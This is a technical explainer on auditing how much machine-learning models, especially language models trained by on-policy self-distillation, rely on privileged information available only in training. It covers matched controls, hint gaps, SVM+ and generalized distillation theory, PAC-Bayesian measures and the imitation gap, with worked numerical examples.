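# Auditing how much trained models rely on privileged information from training

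## What privileged information is and what an audit measures

In machine learning, privileged information is information used to train a model but unavailable to the model when people use it. A hospital might train a program to recognise cancer in microscope images using pathologists' reports on those images, then run the program on new images that no pathologist has examined. Vladimir Vapnik and Akshay Vashist set out the idea as a form of learning theory in 2009. It spread quickly among developers of language models in early 2026, when several groups independently began using a copy of a model that could read worked solutions to train the model itself. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) puts the literature that followed at more than two hundred works by August of that year.

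If a model's score rises after training with privileged information, the developer cannot tell from the score alone whether the privileged information or the extra training that came with it caused the rise. The finished model may also do well only when its input contains something like the privileged information. An audit separates these possibilities by training comparison models and testing the finished model under different conditions.

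### The setting

*Learning Using Privileged Information* (Vapnik and Izmailov, 2015) defines privileged information formally. In ordinary supervised learning, a training example is a pair $(x, y)$, an input and its correct label. Vapnik and Izmailov add privileged information $x^*$ about each example, making it a triple $(x, x^*, y)$ drawn from a fixed but unknown probability distribution $P(x, x^*, y)$. The aim is still to find a rule $f(x)$ that makes as few errors as possible on new cases. The rule takes only $x$ as input, so predicting $y$ well from $x^*$ does not in itself serve this aim.

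Their medical example is the biopsy, where $x$ is the image as pixels, $y$ is the diagnosis (cancer or no cancer), and $x^*$ is the pathologist's report, which describes the cells in words. Such reports exist for past cases because pathologists write them routinely, but a surgeon who needs a decision during an operation cannot wait for one.

When a language model learns mathematics, $x$ is a problem, $y$ is the final answer and $x^*$ is a worked solution. The solution normally ends with $y$, so a teacher that reads it does not need to solve the problem.

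A robot's controller often learns in a simulator. The input $x$ is what the real robot will have, such as camera images and joint angles. The privileged information $x^*$ is the simulator's full state: the exact position, weight and friction of every object, including objects hidden from the camera. The label $y$ is the right action.

Information is privileged because it is available in training but not in use, whatever its content. Vapnik and Izmailov also consider a program that predicts whether an exchange rate will rise. Historical records include the rates that came after each moment of prediction, and these are privileged only because of their timing. A pathologist's report would likewise become ordinary input if the hospital routinely fed reports into the program. An auditor therefore has to determine what input the program will receive in use before measuring anything.

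Privileged information also varies in how tightly it constrains an answer. *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) distinguishes hard privileged information from soft. Hard information, such as the answer to a sum, makes most other responses incoherent. Soft information, such as advice to recommend a mental health provider, leaves the wording and structure of the reply open. In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026), Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues prepared the same successful runs of tool-using agents in three forms: every tool call with its arguments, the tool names alone, and a hint that the model being trained wrote after reading the run.

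### How the information enters training

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. These probabilities can carry more information than a label. For a biopsy image labeled "cancer", a teacher might assign 70% to cancer and 30% to healthy tissue, which also indicates how hard the case is. *Unifying Distillation and Privileged Information* (Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues, 2015) combined distillation with Vapnik's setting by letting the teacher learn from $x^*$ and the student from $x$. A language model produces text in small units called tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token, so a teacher can provide target probabilities at each point in a text. Distillation is on-policy when the student writes that text and off-policy when the text comes from elsewhere.

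The other method is reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The model attempts a problem several times, a program scores each final answer 1 or 0 by comparing it with the known answer, and training makes the better attempts more probable. GRPO, a widely used version, compares each attempt only with the other attempts at the same problem, so the model learns nothing from the problem if they all fail. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the chance that a group of $G$ attempts contains both successes and failures as $1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$, where $p$ is the chance of success on one attempt. With $p$ at 1% and eight attempts, that is about 8%. Developers therefore add hints to hard problems, which raises $p$ and makes a training signal more likely.

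Privileged information can reach the student by at least five routes.

- The teacher receives $x^*$ in its input, and the student learns from the teacher's probabilities.
- The student receives a hint in its own prompt during training and later works without it. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes hints by compressing a reference solution to graded strengths, with level zero as no hint at all.
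- The information determines how much each example or token counts. Lapin, Hein and Schiele (2013), in *Learning Using Privileged Information*, proved that weights on the training examples can always reproduce the solution of SVM+, Vapnik's original method. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled RLVR*, let the reward decide whether a token becomes more or less probable and let a privileged teacher decide only by how much.
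- A critic or a grader receives $x^*$. A critic is a component that estimates during training how well an attempt will turn out, and *VASPO* (2026) gives it privileged information while the student answers without any. The grader in reinforcement learning with checkable rewards holds the reference answer.
- The information decides which texts the student trains on. In the older methods STaR and ReST, as Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, describe them, a model writes out reasoning with the help of hints or answers, and the developers keep the texts that reach the known answer or earn a reward.

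*Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach* (2026) lists other ways to use $x^*$ in training. In some methods, $x^*$ sets how noisy the training labels are assumed to be. In another, an output with access to $x^*$ and an output without it share the same internal representation.

The same information can reach the student by several of these routes, and the route changes what the student gets from it. A grader that applies a rubric returns one number for a whole response, while the same rubric in the teacher's input changes the teacher's probabilities at every token. An audit that removes $x^*$ from one place may therefore leave it in another. If a developer deletes the solutions from the teacher's input but keeps the reference answers in the grader, the comparison covers only the solutions.

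### One step of on-policy self-distillation

On-policy self-distillation (OPSD) takes the first of these routes without a larger teacher model. Zhao and colleagues use a single language model as both student and teacher. The student receives only the problem, while the teacher also receives the worked solution, so any advantage the teacher has comes from its input. One training step runs as follows.

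1. The student reads the problem $x$ and writes an attempt $\hat y$, of at most 1,024 tokens in the main experiments.
2. The teacher, a copy of the model frozen as it was before training, reads the problem, the solution $x^*$ and an instruction to reason through the problem itself. It writes nothing. At each position in the student's attempt it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the attempt so far.
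3. The student's own probabilities at the same positions stand beside the teacher's. For the Qwen3 models, whose vocabulary has about 150,000 tokens, Robert and Qader put each of the two tables at roughly 1,024 by 150,000 entries.
4. The training program measures the difference between the two at each position, averages over the attempt and adjusts the student's weights to reduce it. The teacher's weights do not move.

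The usual measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a teacher distribution $p_T$ and a student distribution $p_S$ over tokens $v$ it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_T \,\|\, p_S) = \sum_v p_T(v)\,\log\frac{p_T(v)}{p_S(v)} .$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Suppose that at some point in its attempt the student can either factor an equation or expand it, and it gives each option a probability of 50%. The teacher's solution factors the equation, and the teacher gives factoring a probability of 80%. The divergence is then $0.8 \log 1.6 + 0.2 \log 0.4$, or about 0.19 with natural logarithms. The gradient at each token is proportional to $p_S(v) - p_T(v)$, so the update raises the student's probability of factoring and lowers its probability of expanding.

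Written with $\pi_\theta$ for the student and $\pi_0$ for the frozen copy, the loss over the whole training set is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,x^*)}\;\mathbb{E}_{\hat y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{1}{|\hat y|}\sum_{n=1}^{|\hat y|} \mathrm{KL}\Big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x, x^*, \hat y_{<n}) \,\Big\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, \hat y_{<n})\Big)\right],$$

where $\hat y_{<n}$ is the part of the attempt before position $n$. The privileged information appears once, among the teacher's conditions. No term depends on whether the attempt reached the right answer.

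The order of the two distributions affects what the student learns. The form above, forward KL, heavily penalises a student for giving almost no probability to an output that the teacher gives high probability, so the student tends to cover all the teacher's likely outputs. The reverse form, $\mathrm{KL}(p_S \| p_T)$, lets the student concentrate on one of them. In Zhao and colleagues' test of the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, forward KL raised the score from 36.7 to 43.9 by step 50, and reverse KL raised it to 37.5. Penaloza and colleagues use the name OPSD for a different objective, which maximises a reward minus a reverse-KL penalty, so two systems described as OPSD may have learned from different signals.

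Many implementations also cap each vocabulary item's contribution to the sum, because stylistic words such as connectives can otherwise outweigh mathematical ones. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) uses a cap of 0.05. In the example above, this cap would reduce the contribution of "factoring" from 0.38 to 0.05 but leave that of "expanding" at −0.18. The total would then be negative, so a capped loss in a training log is not a distance between teacher and student.

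A student cannot always close the distance. If the wording of the problem indicates that factoring will work, the student can learn the cue. If only the solution reveals it, the best the student can do is to match the teacher's average behaviour over all the solutions that such a problem might have. Conditional mutual information measures how much of this hidden dependence there is:

$$I(Y; X^* \mid X) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(Y \mid X, X^*)\,\big\|\,P(Y \mid X)\big)\Big].$$

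The mutual information is the average divergence between a prediction of $Y$ that uses $x^*$ and the best prediction from $x$ alone. For a question with four possible answers and an $x^*$ that names the right one, it is two bits if $x$ gives no clue and zero if $x$ already determines the answer. The imitation gap is the difference between what a better-informed teacher does and what a student learns by imitating it.

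The student may also copy the wrong part of the teacher's behaviour. Yang and colleagues quote an answer in which a model trained by OPSD cites "the reference solution", although its input contained none. Traces of information that the model did not receive are called leakage. In their experiment, leakage became more frequent throughout 100 training steps, while accuracy on held-out problems peaked within the first 10 to 20.

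### Contribution, hint gap and unaided performance

At the start of training, teacher and student are the same model. Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, point out that without $x^*$, and with all other settings equal, the two would give identical probabilities and the loss would be zero. In practice, other settings often differ. For example, Zhao and colleagues use Qwen3 models and pair a teacher that writes out long reasoning before it answers (thinking mode) with a student that answers directly. Even without the solutions, that teacher's probabilities differ from the student's, so the student still has something to learn, and part of any improvement may come from this difference in mode.

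An audit therefore needs a matched control: a model that goes through identical training, except that the developer has removed, shuffled or replaced the privileged information. Let $U(M)$ be the unaided performance of a model $M$, its score on new problems without the privileged information, and let $A(M)$ be its score on the same problems with a hint in the input. For a base model $M_0$, a trained model $M_1$ and a matched control $M_c$,

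$$\text{total gain} = U(M_1) - U(M_0),$$
$$\text{contribution} = U(M_1) - U(M_c),$$
$$\text{hint gap of } M = A(M) - U(M).$$

In an invented example, a developer trains a mathematics model by OPSD with worked solutions and tests it on 1,000 new problems, once without hints and once with an outline of each solution as a hint. The developer also trains a matched control without the solutions and tests it on the same problems without hints.

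| Model (invented figures) | Without hint | With hint | Hint gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 80% | 30 points |
| Trained with solutions | 60% | 85% | 25 points |
| Matched control | 58% | not tested | unknown |

The total gain is 10 points and the contribution is 2. The control gained the other 8 points without any solutions. If the control had scored 50%, the contribution would have been 10 points, even though the trained model and its scores would have been the same. No test of the trained model alone can reveal the contribution, because it is the difference between the results of two training runs.

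Real experiments have produced much the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues trained the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with polished solutions and measured a gain of 3.10 points over the base model after 100 steps. Their control without solutions gained 1.80 points, so the solutions contributed 1.30 points, with a 95% interval from 0.20 to 2.41. Even that small contribution is uncertain, because it was not statistically significant after correction for the six kinds of reference they compared. Li and colleagues averaged scores over three sizes of Qwen3 and found 53.5% for the base models, 56.2% after training with full solutions and 55.4% after training without them. Training with solutions therefore gained 2.7 points, of which the solutions contributed 0.8.

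Gain and contribution can have opposite signs. When Zhang and colleagues trained another model, SmolLM3-3B, every version performed worse than the base model by step 100, but the version with complete reasoning traces had declined less than the control. The gain was therefore negative, although the traces' contribution was positive. A developer who looked only at the gain would have concluded that the traces were useless or harmful.

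The hint gap instead measures how much a given model benefits from a hint when it answers. In the invented example, the gap shrank from 30 points to 25 because the unaided score rose by 10 points and the aided score by only 5. A model that scored 50% without the hint and 75% with it would also have a gap of 25 points, even though it had learned nothing that helps it unaided and had become worse at using hints. If training damaged a model so badly that it scored 20% with or without the hint, the gap would be zero. An audit should therefore report both scores along with their difference.

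The smaller gap also doesn't show that the solutions reduced the model's need for hints, because the developer never gave the control a hint. If the control had scored 83% with one, its gap would also be 25 points, and the shrinkage would come from the training in general. The remaining 25 points don't prove harm either, since most solvers do better with an outline, whatever their training. Xia and colleagues propose a finer measure, hint reliance, which takes the correct answers the model gave with a hint and compares the probability it assigns to them with and without the hint.

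Unaided performance is the measure closest to what users will experience, but it doesn't identify what produced the score. If a model scores 60%, privileged information could have contributed 2 points or 10. The model may be relying on a shortcut, a cue that happens to predict the answer in the training data but fails where the intended skill would succeed. The score may also understate what the model can do, in which case better prompts, more samples or brief further training would bring out more. This is called elicitation.

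The contribution also depends on the test conditions. In SmolLM3-3B, Zhang and colleagues found that complete traces added 2.00 points at step 50 when students could think before answering, but subtracted 10.63 points when the same students had to answer directly.

A small measured contribution may also be due to sampling error. If the invented scores of 60% and 58% came from one attempt at each of 1,000 problems and the two models' errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.2 points, larger than the two-point contribution. The AIME has only thirty questions, so one changed answer moves the score by more than three points. Comparing the models problem by problem usually reduces the sampling error, as do repeated attempts and training runs.

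## Working out whether the information can help

Before anyone trains a model, an auditor can use the theory of learning using privileged information to judge how much the information is likely to help. Most of the theory concerns how many examples a student needs. The finished rule takes only $x$ as input, but privileged information may help the student find a good rule from fewer examples. The proofs depend on conditions, some of which a developer can test in advance.

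### Slack and SVM+

A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with a flat boundary. It computes $w\cdot x+b$ and predicts $+1$ if the result is positive and $-1$ if it is negative. Training looks for the boundary with the widest margin, which means the smallest $w$ that satisfies $y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)\ge 1$ for every example. If the classes overlap, no boundary can do this. The SVM then allows each example a slack $\xi_i\ge 0$, the amount by which it falls short, and adds the total slack to the quantity it minimises:

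$$\min_{w,b,\xi}\ \tfrac12\|w\|^2+C\sum_{i=1}^n \xi_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)\ge 1-\xi_i .$$

An example with a slack of 0.5 is on the correct side of the boundary but inside the margin, and one with a slack of 1.5 is on the wrong side. The constant $C$ sets how heavily the training objective penalizes slack.

Vapnik and Izmailov point out that this problem has more unknowns than examples, because the SVM must estimate a slack for each of the $n$ examples as well as the coordinates of $w$. Their guess is that the extra unknowns slow learning down. A teacher who knew the right slacks could remove them. *Learning to Transfer Privileged Information* (2014) calls this imaginary teacher a slack oracle. Real teachers don't know the slacks, but a pathologist's report may indicate which images are hard to classify. SVM+, which Vapnik introduced in 2006 and developed with Vashist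 in *A new learning paradigm* (2009), therefore computes each slack from $x^*$ with a correcting function, $w^*\cdot x^*_i+b^*$:

$$\min_{w,b,w^*,b^*}\ \tfrac12\|w\|^2+\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|w^*\|^2+C\sum_{i=1}^n (w^*\cdot x^*_i+b^*)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)\ge 1-(w^*\cdot x^*_i+b^*),\qquad w^*\cdot x^*_i+b^*\ge 0 .$$

Suppose each report rates the clarity of the image from 0 to 10, and training produces the correcting function $1.5-0.15\times\text{clarity}$. An image rated 2 gets a slack of 1.2, so the boundary may misclassify it without further penalty. An image rated 10 gets no slack. With 1,000 images, an ordinary SVM estimates 1,000 slacks, while SVM+ estimates two numbers that determine them all. The developer discards the correcting function after training.

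The saving disappears if the correcting function is too flexible. The penalty $\gamma$ keeps the function simple. Lapin, Hein and Schiele proved that without this penalty ($\gamma=0$), SVM+ becomes an ordinary soft-margin SVM when the $n$ privileged vectors are linearly independent, because the correcting function can then produce any set of slacks. Vectors of random numbers would meet the independence condition if they were long enough.

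### From $1/\sqrt n$ to $1/n$

The claim that privileged information speeds up learning comes from bounds on error. These bounds depend on the flexibility of a set of rules, measured by its VC dimension $d$, the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. If some rule in the set fits all $n$ training examples perfectly, its error on new cases is at most of order $d/n$. Otherwise the error can exceed the training error by an amount of order $\sqrt{d/n}$. Both expressions leave out logarithmic factors and a term for the confidence level.

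If $d=10$ and we ignore the constants, a developer who wants this term to be at most one percentage point needs 1,000 examples at the fast rate ($10/n=0.01$) and 100,000 at the slow rate ($\sqrt{10/n}=0.01$). For half a percentage point, the developer needs 2,000 and 400,000. Vapnik and Izmailov give a similar comparison of 320 examples against 100,000. These figures compare guarantees, and a particular student may learn faster than its guarantee.

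Vapnik and Vashist proved the fast rate for a student that receives the true slacks of the best rule. For a student that must learn a correcting function, they proved only that the excess error depends on how quickly that function improves, and the standard rate for that improvement is again the slow one. Vapnik and Izmailov expect a skilled teacher to choose an $x^*$ that allows faster learning, but they call this a guess too.

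In 2010, Pechyony and Vapnik, in *On the Theory of Learning with Privileged Information*, replaced the guess with explicit conditions. They studied a simplified relative of SVM+ called Privileged ERM, where ERM stands for empirical risk minimisation, the choice of the rule with the lowest training loss. Privileged ERM chooses a decision rule $h$ and a correcting function $\phi$ together by minimising the sum over all examples of

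$$\frac1C\,\ell^*(\phi(x^*),y)+\big[\ell(h(x),y)-\ell^*(\phi(x^*),y)\big]_+ ,$$

where $\ell$ and $\ell^*$ are the losses of the two functions and $[t]_+$ is $t$ if positive and zero otherwise. The second term penalises $h$ only when its loss exceeds the allowance that $\phi$ sets for that example. Pechyony and Vapnik proved that the error of the resulting rule approaches that of the best available rule at a rate of $1/n$, up to a logarithm, under these conditions:

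- Some correcting function reproduces the best rule's loss exactly on every example that can occur.
- If a correcting function sets lower losses than any decision rule can achieve, the rules exceed its allowances by at least some fixed average amount.
- Pairs of functions that score almost as well as the best pair also behave much like it, and $n$ is large enough relative to a constant that measures this.

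Exact reproduction is the most demanding condition. If it fails, the bound still shrinks at the fast rate, but towards the error of the correcting function that training favours, which may be higher than the best rule's error. Under the theorem, the student could then quickly settle on a worse rule than it would eventually have found without $x^*$.

Pechyony and Vapnik also constructed a case in which privileged information provably helps. There are four possible inputs, and the best rule has an error of $1/4-2\varepsilon$, while a very different rule has an error of $1/4+\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon=0.001$ these errors are 24.8% and 25.1%, so a student needs many examples to tell the rules apart, and the slow rate persists up to about 55,000 examples. The teacher arranges $x^*$ so that every correcting function compatible with the inferior rule has an error of at least 50%. With this help,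 the fast-rate bound applies from 12 examples onwards. They left open the question of when SVM+ itself is provably better than an SVM.

### How complex the information may be

Sharoni and Sabato (2023), in *On the Capacity Limits of Privileged ERM*, found a mistake in that proof. Pechyony and Vapnik claimed that the VC dimension of the combined problem is $d+d^*$, where $d^*$ is the VC dimension of the correcting functions. Sharoni and Sabato constructed sets of functions with $d=d^*=1$ whose combination has dimension 3. For losses that are either 0 or 1, they proved a corrected upper limit of about $13.77(d+d^*+1)$. This limit still grows in proportion to $d+d^*$, so in that setting the correction increases the constant in the bound but doesn't change how the bound depends on $n$.

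Sharoni and Sabato also proved that the guarantee with $x^*$ can match or beat the ordinary one only if $d^*$ is at most about $2.25d$. In their version of Privileged ERM, the correcting function marks training examples for the student to ignore, and each ignored example adds as much to the combined training loss as an error does. Ignoring examples therefore cannot bring that loss below the ordinary training error, so any improvement in the guarantee has to come from the terms for statistical uncertainty, which grow with $d^*$.

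This limit affects cases where $x^*$ is richer than $x$, such as training with high-resolution images when the model will see only low-resolution ones. But the capacity is that of the functions that read $x^*$, so a developer can reduce it by condensing each pathologist's report to a few fields. The result also concerns one algorithm and its worst-case guarantees. Sharoni and Sabato suggest that rich information could still help with computation, for instance by identifying outliers that would otherwise distort the optimisation.

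### Generalized distillation

SVM+ is specific to support vector machines. Lopez-Paz and colleagues designed generalized distillation for any pair of classifiers, and it has two stages.

1. The developer trains a teacher $f_t$ to predict $y$ from $x^*$. The teacher's scores on the training examples become soft labels, $s_i=\sigma(f_t(x^*_i)/T)$. The softmax function $\sigma(z)_k=e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$ turns scores into probabilities, and $T$ is a temperature.
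2. The developer trains a student $f_s$, which reads only $x$, to minimise

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[(1-\lambda)\,\ell\big(y_i,\sigma(f_s(x_i))\big)+\lambda\,\ell\big(s_i,\sigma(f_s(x_i))\big)\Big],\qquad \ell(y,\hat y)=-\sum_k y_k\log\hat y_k .$$

The temperature $T$ controls how evenly the soft labels spread probability across the classes. If the teacher scores an image 2 for cancer and 0 for healthy tissue, the probabilities are 88% and 12% at $T=1$, 73% and 27% at $T=2$, and 55% and 45% at $T=10$. At very high temperatures, all images get nearly the same soft label, so the labels carry almost no information from $x^*$.

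The imitation weight $\lambda$ runs from 0, where the student trains only on the true labels, to 1, where it trains only on the teacher's predictions. Because the loss $\ell$ is linear in its first argument, the student in effect trains on the single target $(1-\lambda)y_i+\lambda s_i$. With a true label of cancer, $T=2$ and $\lambda=0.5$, that target is about 87% cancer and 13% healthy.

To explain why this should work, Lopez-Paz and colleagues set $\lambda=1$ and compare three learning rates. Let $R$ be the error on new cases, $f$ the true function, and $|\mathcal F_s|$ and $|\mathcal F_t|$ the capacities of the student's and teacher's sets of functions. They assume

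$$R(f_s)-R(f)\le O\!\left(\frac{|\mathcal F_s|}{\sqrt n}\right)+\varepsilon_s\quad\text{(student alone)},$$
$$R(f_t)-R(f)\le O\!\left(\frac{|\mathcal F_t|}{n}\right)+\varepsilon_t\quad\text{(teacher)},$$
$$R(f_s)-R(f_t)\le O\!\left(\frac{|\mathcal F_s|}{n^{\alpha}}\right)+\varepsilon_l\quad\text{(student learning from teacher)},$$

with $\alpha$ between ½ and 1. The $\varepsilon$ terms are errors that remain however many examples there are. Adding the teacher's bound to the bound for learning from the teacher gives

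$$R(f_s)-R(f)\le O\!\left(\frac{|\mathcal F_s|+|\mathcal F_t|}{n^{\alpha}}\right)+\varepsilon_l+\varepsilon_t .$$

Only this addition is proved, and the three rates are assumed, including the teacher's fast rate and the value of $\alpha$. Lopez-Paz and colleagues argue for $\alpha>\tfrac12$ on the grounds that a soft label contains more information than a hard one, but they present this conclusion as a belief.

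The outcome depends heavily on these assumptions. Suppose the student's capacity is 10, the teacher's is 1, $n=10{,}000$, all constants are 1, and all $\varepsilon$ terms are zero. Without a teacher, the student's bound is 0.10. With a teacher, the bound is 0.0011 if $\alpha=1$, but 0.11 if $\alpha=\tfrac12$, which is slightly worse than having no teacher. The term $\varepsilon_l$ matters as much, because it measures how far the student falls short of the teacher when the student can read only $x$. If $\varepsilon_l$ were 0.10, the advantage would vanish even with $\alpha=1$.

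### The objection that the proofs assume the transfer

Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information* that existing proofs either assume that knowledge passes from teacher to student or show it only in narrow cases. They draw two requirements from Vapnik and Izmailov. A rule that uses $x^*$ must be more accurate than the best rule without it, and some of that advantage must carry over to the student. A developer can easily measure the accuracy of a rule that uses $x^*$, but Provodin and colleagues find little theory on when the advantage carries over.

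In their review, the fast rate for SVMs holds only for the families of functions that Vapnik and Izmailov consider, and the argument for generalized distillation requires a value of $\alpha$ that is hard to ensure in general. Another proof establishes the fast rate for convolutional networks, but it assumes without verification that the model's variance can be made arbitrarily small. An analysis of privileged information about noisy labels covers only linear regression.

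They work through one further case in detail. Yang, Sanghavi and colleagues (2022) had proved that distillation makes estimates more precise in a linear model when the student also trains on unlabelled examples. In this model $y=x\cdot w+x^*\cdot v+\text{noise}$, with $x$ and $x^*$ independent. Provodin and colleagues repeated the derivation without the unlabelled examples. With $p$ ordinary features, $p^*$ privileged ones and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error in the student's estimate of $w$ is

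$$\frac{p\,(\sigma^2+\|v\|^2)}{n-p-1}\ \text{ for ordinary regression},\qquad \frac{p\,\|v\|^2}{n-p-1}+\frac{p\,\sigma^2}{n-p-p^*-1}\ \text{ after distillation},$$

apart from a smaller term. The error after distillation is larger, because the teacher has $p^*$ more coefficients to estimate from the same data. With $p=10$, $p^*=20$, $\sigma^2=\|v\|^2=1$ and 100 examples, it is 0.257 instead of 0.225. With 1,000 examples the difference is about 1%. The improvement in the original analysis therefore came from the unlabelled data.

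The objection holds for most of the theory. Pechyony and Vapnik's theorem, which Provodin and colleagues do not discuss, covers any bounded loss, not just SVMs, but its central condition is open to the same criticism. A correcting function that reproduces the best rule's loss on every example already contains most of what the student needs to learn. *Toward Privileged Foundation Models* (2026) makes a similar assumption. It considers summary statistics, such as averages, of the dataset that a model receives as input. These statistics can be computed from the input, so they add no new information, but they can lower the error of a model whose architecture computes them poorly. One condition in the paper's analysis is that for every useful teacher there is a student that matches the teacher's predictions from ordinary inputs alone.

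A lack of proof does not show that transfer fails, and Provodin and colleagues say they have not disproved it. But when they re-ran published distillation experiments, more data or longer training removed the advantage, which is separate evidence against transfer.

### Potential and realization

In *Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach*, Bokov, Schmitt and colleagues separate the potential of privileged information from its realization. The potential is the improvement available to a model that could keep using $x^*$, and the realization is the part of that improvement that remains when $x^*$ is removed.

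PAC-Bayes theory bounds the average error of a whole distribution of rules. The distribution starts as a prior $\pi$, fixed before training, and shifts towards rules with a low training loss $r(h)$. For a resulting distribution $\rho$, the bound increases with

$$\mathbb E_{h\sim\rho}[r(h)]+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)+\log(1/\delta)}{\beta},$$

where $\delta$ is the permitted chance that the bound fails and $\beta$ sets how strongly the training data shift the distribution. The lowest bound comes from the Gibbs posterior, which multiplies each rule's prior weight by $e^{-\beta r(h)}$. Its bound depends on the data through a single number, the partition function $Z=\mathbb E_{h\sim\pi}[e^{-\beta r(h)}]$, and a larger $Z$ means a lower bound. Bokov and colleagues compute $Z$ for rules that read $x$ and $Z^*$ for rules that read both $x$ and $x^*$. Their measure is the log-partition gap,

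$$\Delta Z=\log Z^*-\log Z .$$

Suppose there are only two rules, with equal prior weight and training errors of 20% and 40%, and that $x^*$ would reduce the first rule's error to 5%. With $\beta=20$, $Z$ is about 0.0093 and $Z^*$ is about 0.184, so the gap is 2.98.

For losses between 0 and 1, a positive gap means that the error bound is lower for the model that keeps $x^*$ than for the model that never had it. The reduction in training loss then more than offsets the increase in the bound from added complexity. A positive gap does not guarantee that the actual error is lower, because an upper bound can fall without the error falling. Bokov and colleagues prove a stricter condition for showing that the actual error is lower, and this condition also depends on the product of $Z$ and $Z^*$.

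A positive gap also does not show that a student without $x^*$ will benefit. To address realization, the paper converts each rule that uses $x^*$ into one that does not, for instance by averaging over the likely values of $x^*$. If the conversion raises the average training loss by $D$, the paper gives $\Delta Z>\beta D$ as a sufficient condition for the converted rules to have a smaller bound than ordinary training.

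No problem can meet this condition, because the converted rules read only $x$ and have the same prior as the ordinary ones, and the ordinary Gibbs posterior has the lowest bound of any distribution over such rules. Jensen's inequality gives the same result: $\log Z\ge\log Z^*-\beta D$, so $\Delta Z$ never exceeds $\beta D$. In the two-rule example, $D$ is just under 0.15 and $\beta D$ is 3.00, slightly above the gap of 2.98. The gap can therefore indicate at most that the information might help.

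The paper tests it on two small models. One estimates two overlapping clusters from eight points, and $x^*$ is the cluster that each point came from. Across different degrees of overlap, with 14 datasets for each, the gap and the improvement on test data correlated at 0.911. The losses in this test have no upper limit, so the theorems do not strictly apply. The sign is also uninformative here because, with the losses as defined, $\Delta Z$ equals the log-probability of the eight true cluster labels given the eight points, which cannot be above zero. Judging by the sign would have meant expecting no benefit in any setting, so only the relative size of the gap was useful.

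The other model is a Gaussian process classifier, a flexible method for small datasets, trained on 50 points with unreliable labels near a circular boundary. Here $x^*$ is a noisy measure of each point's distance from the boundary, and it lets the model give less weight to doubtful labels. Adding more noise to $x^*$ shrank the gap and the gain in accuracy to zero together. The design partly guarantees this result, because heavy noise makes most values of $x^*$ large, and the model treats labels with large values as reliable. It then gives almost every label full weight and becomes the same as the baseline.

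Neither test involved a neural network. Bokov and colleagues note that partition functions may be hard to compute for large models, and that nobody has yet worked out how to convert the size of the gap into a predicted gain.

### What to check before training

Bounds based on VC dimension are far too loose to predict a large language model's score, but an auditor can still use the theory to predict the sign and rough size of the contribution, and how it should change with more data.

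A first test that takes little compute is to compare a small model's accuracy on held-out examples with and without access to $x^*$. If access does not raise accuracy, a teacher that reads $x^*$ has no better answers to pass on. The information could still help by showing which examples are hard or badly labelled, as in SVM+. The comparison is almost useless when $x^*$ is a worked solution, because worked solutions normally contain the answer.

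The auditor can then test how much of $x^*$ is predictable from $x$. Vapnik and Izmailov describe a training method that selects useful features of $x^*$, fits a regression to predict each one from $x$, and gives the predictions to the student as extra inputs. They tried it on aerial video, where the student had 15 features from a low-resolution camera and the privileged information was 116 features from a high-resolution one. With 192 training examples, the predicted features closed almost 70% of the gap in error rate between the two cameras. Features that the regression cannot predict on held-out examples are poor candidates for transfer by this method.

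A learning curve without $x^*$ shows whether faster learning would matter. The developer trains a small baseline on a quarter, a half and all of the data. If the score has levelled off, the theory of learning rates gives little reason to expect a large contribution from $x^*$. However, the contribution may grow at first as data is added, as it did in the video experiment when the training set increased from 64 to 192 examples.

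The auditor should also compare the complexity of $x^*$ with the number of examples. If a linear correcting function has as many features as there are examples, it may be able to fit any slacks, and a short summary of $x^*$ would be safer. If a small model with a computable partition function is available, the log-partition gap can help rank candidate summaries, but the auditor should not use its sign to decide whether to use a summary.

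These predictions are most useful if the auditor writes them down before seeing any results. If the student's learning curve is nearly flat, the auditor might predict that the privileged information contributes less than two points, and that this contribution shrinks when the developer doubles the number of problems. If the measured contribution is eight points and grows with more problems, faster learning is an unlikely explanation, and the auditor should check whether the control differed from the trained model in some other way.

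## Working out when a student cannot follow a better-informed teacher

A teacher with privileged information can make the right choice every time and still be a poor example to imitate, because its choices depend on something the student cannot see. An auditor can work out on paper when this will happen and how much of the teacher's behaviour a student could copy at best.

### A choice between two doors

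Suppose one of two doors hides a reward of +1 and the other a penalty of −1, with both arrangements equally likely. The teacher sees which door is right and opens it immediately. The student does not see this, but it can look behind a door before choosing, which lowers its reward by 0.1.

The teacher opens the left door in half of its demonstrations and the right door in the other half, from a starting position that always looks the same to the student. A student that imitates these demonstrations learns to open each door with 50% probability and earns an average reward of 0. A student that always looked first would earn 0.9. More demonstrations would not help, because the teacher doesn't need to look and so never demonstrates looking.

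*A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) uses a harsher version, in which the reward is 10 for finding gold, −100 for finding a tiger and −1 for listening at the doors. If listening always reveals where the tiger is and later rewards are not discounted, the imitator averages −45 and an agent that listens first earns 9.

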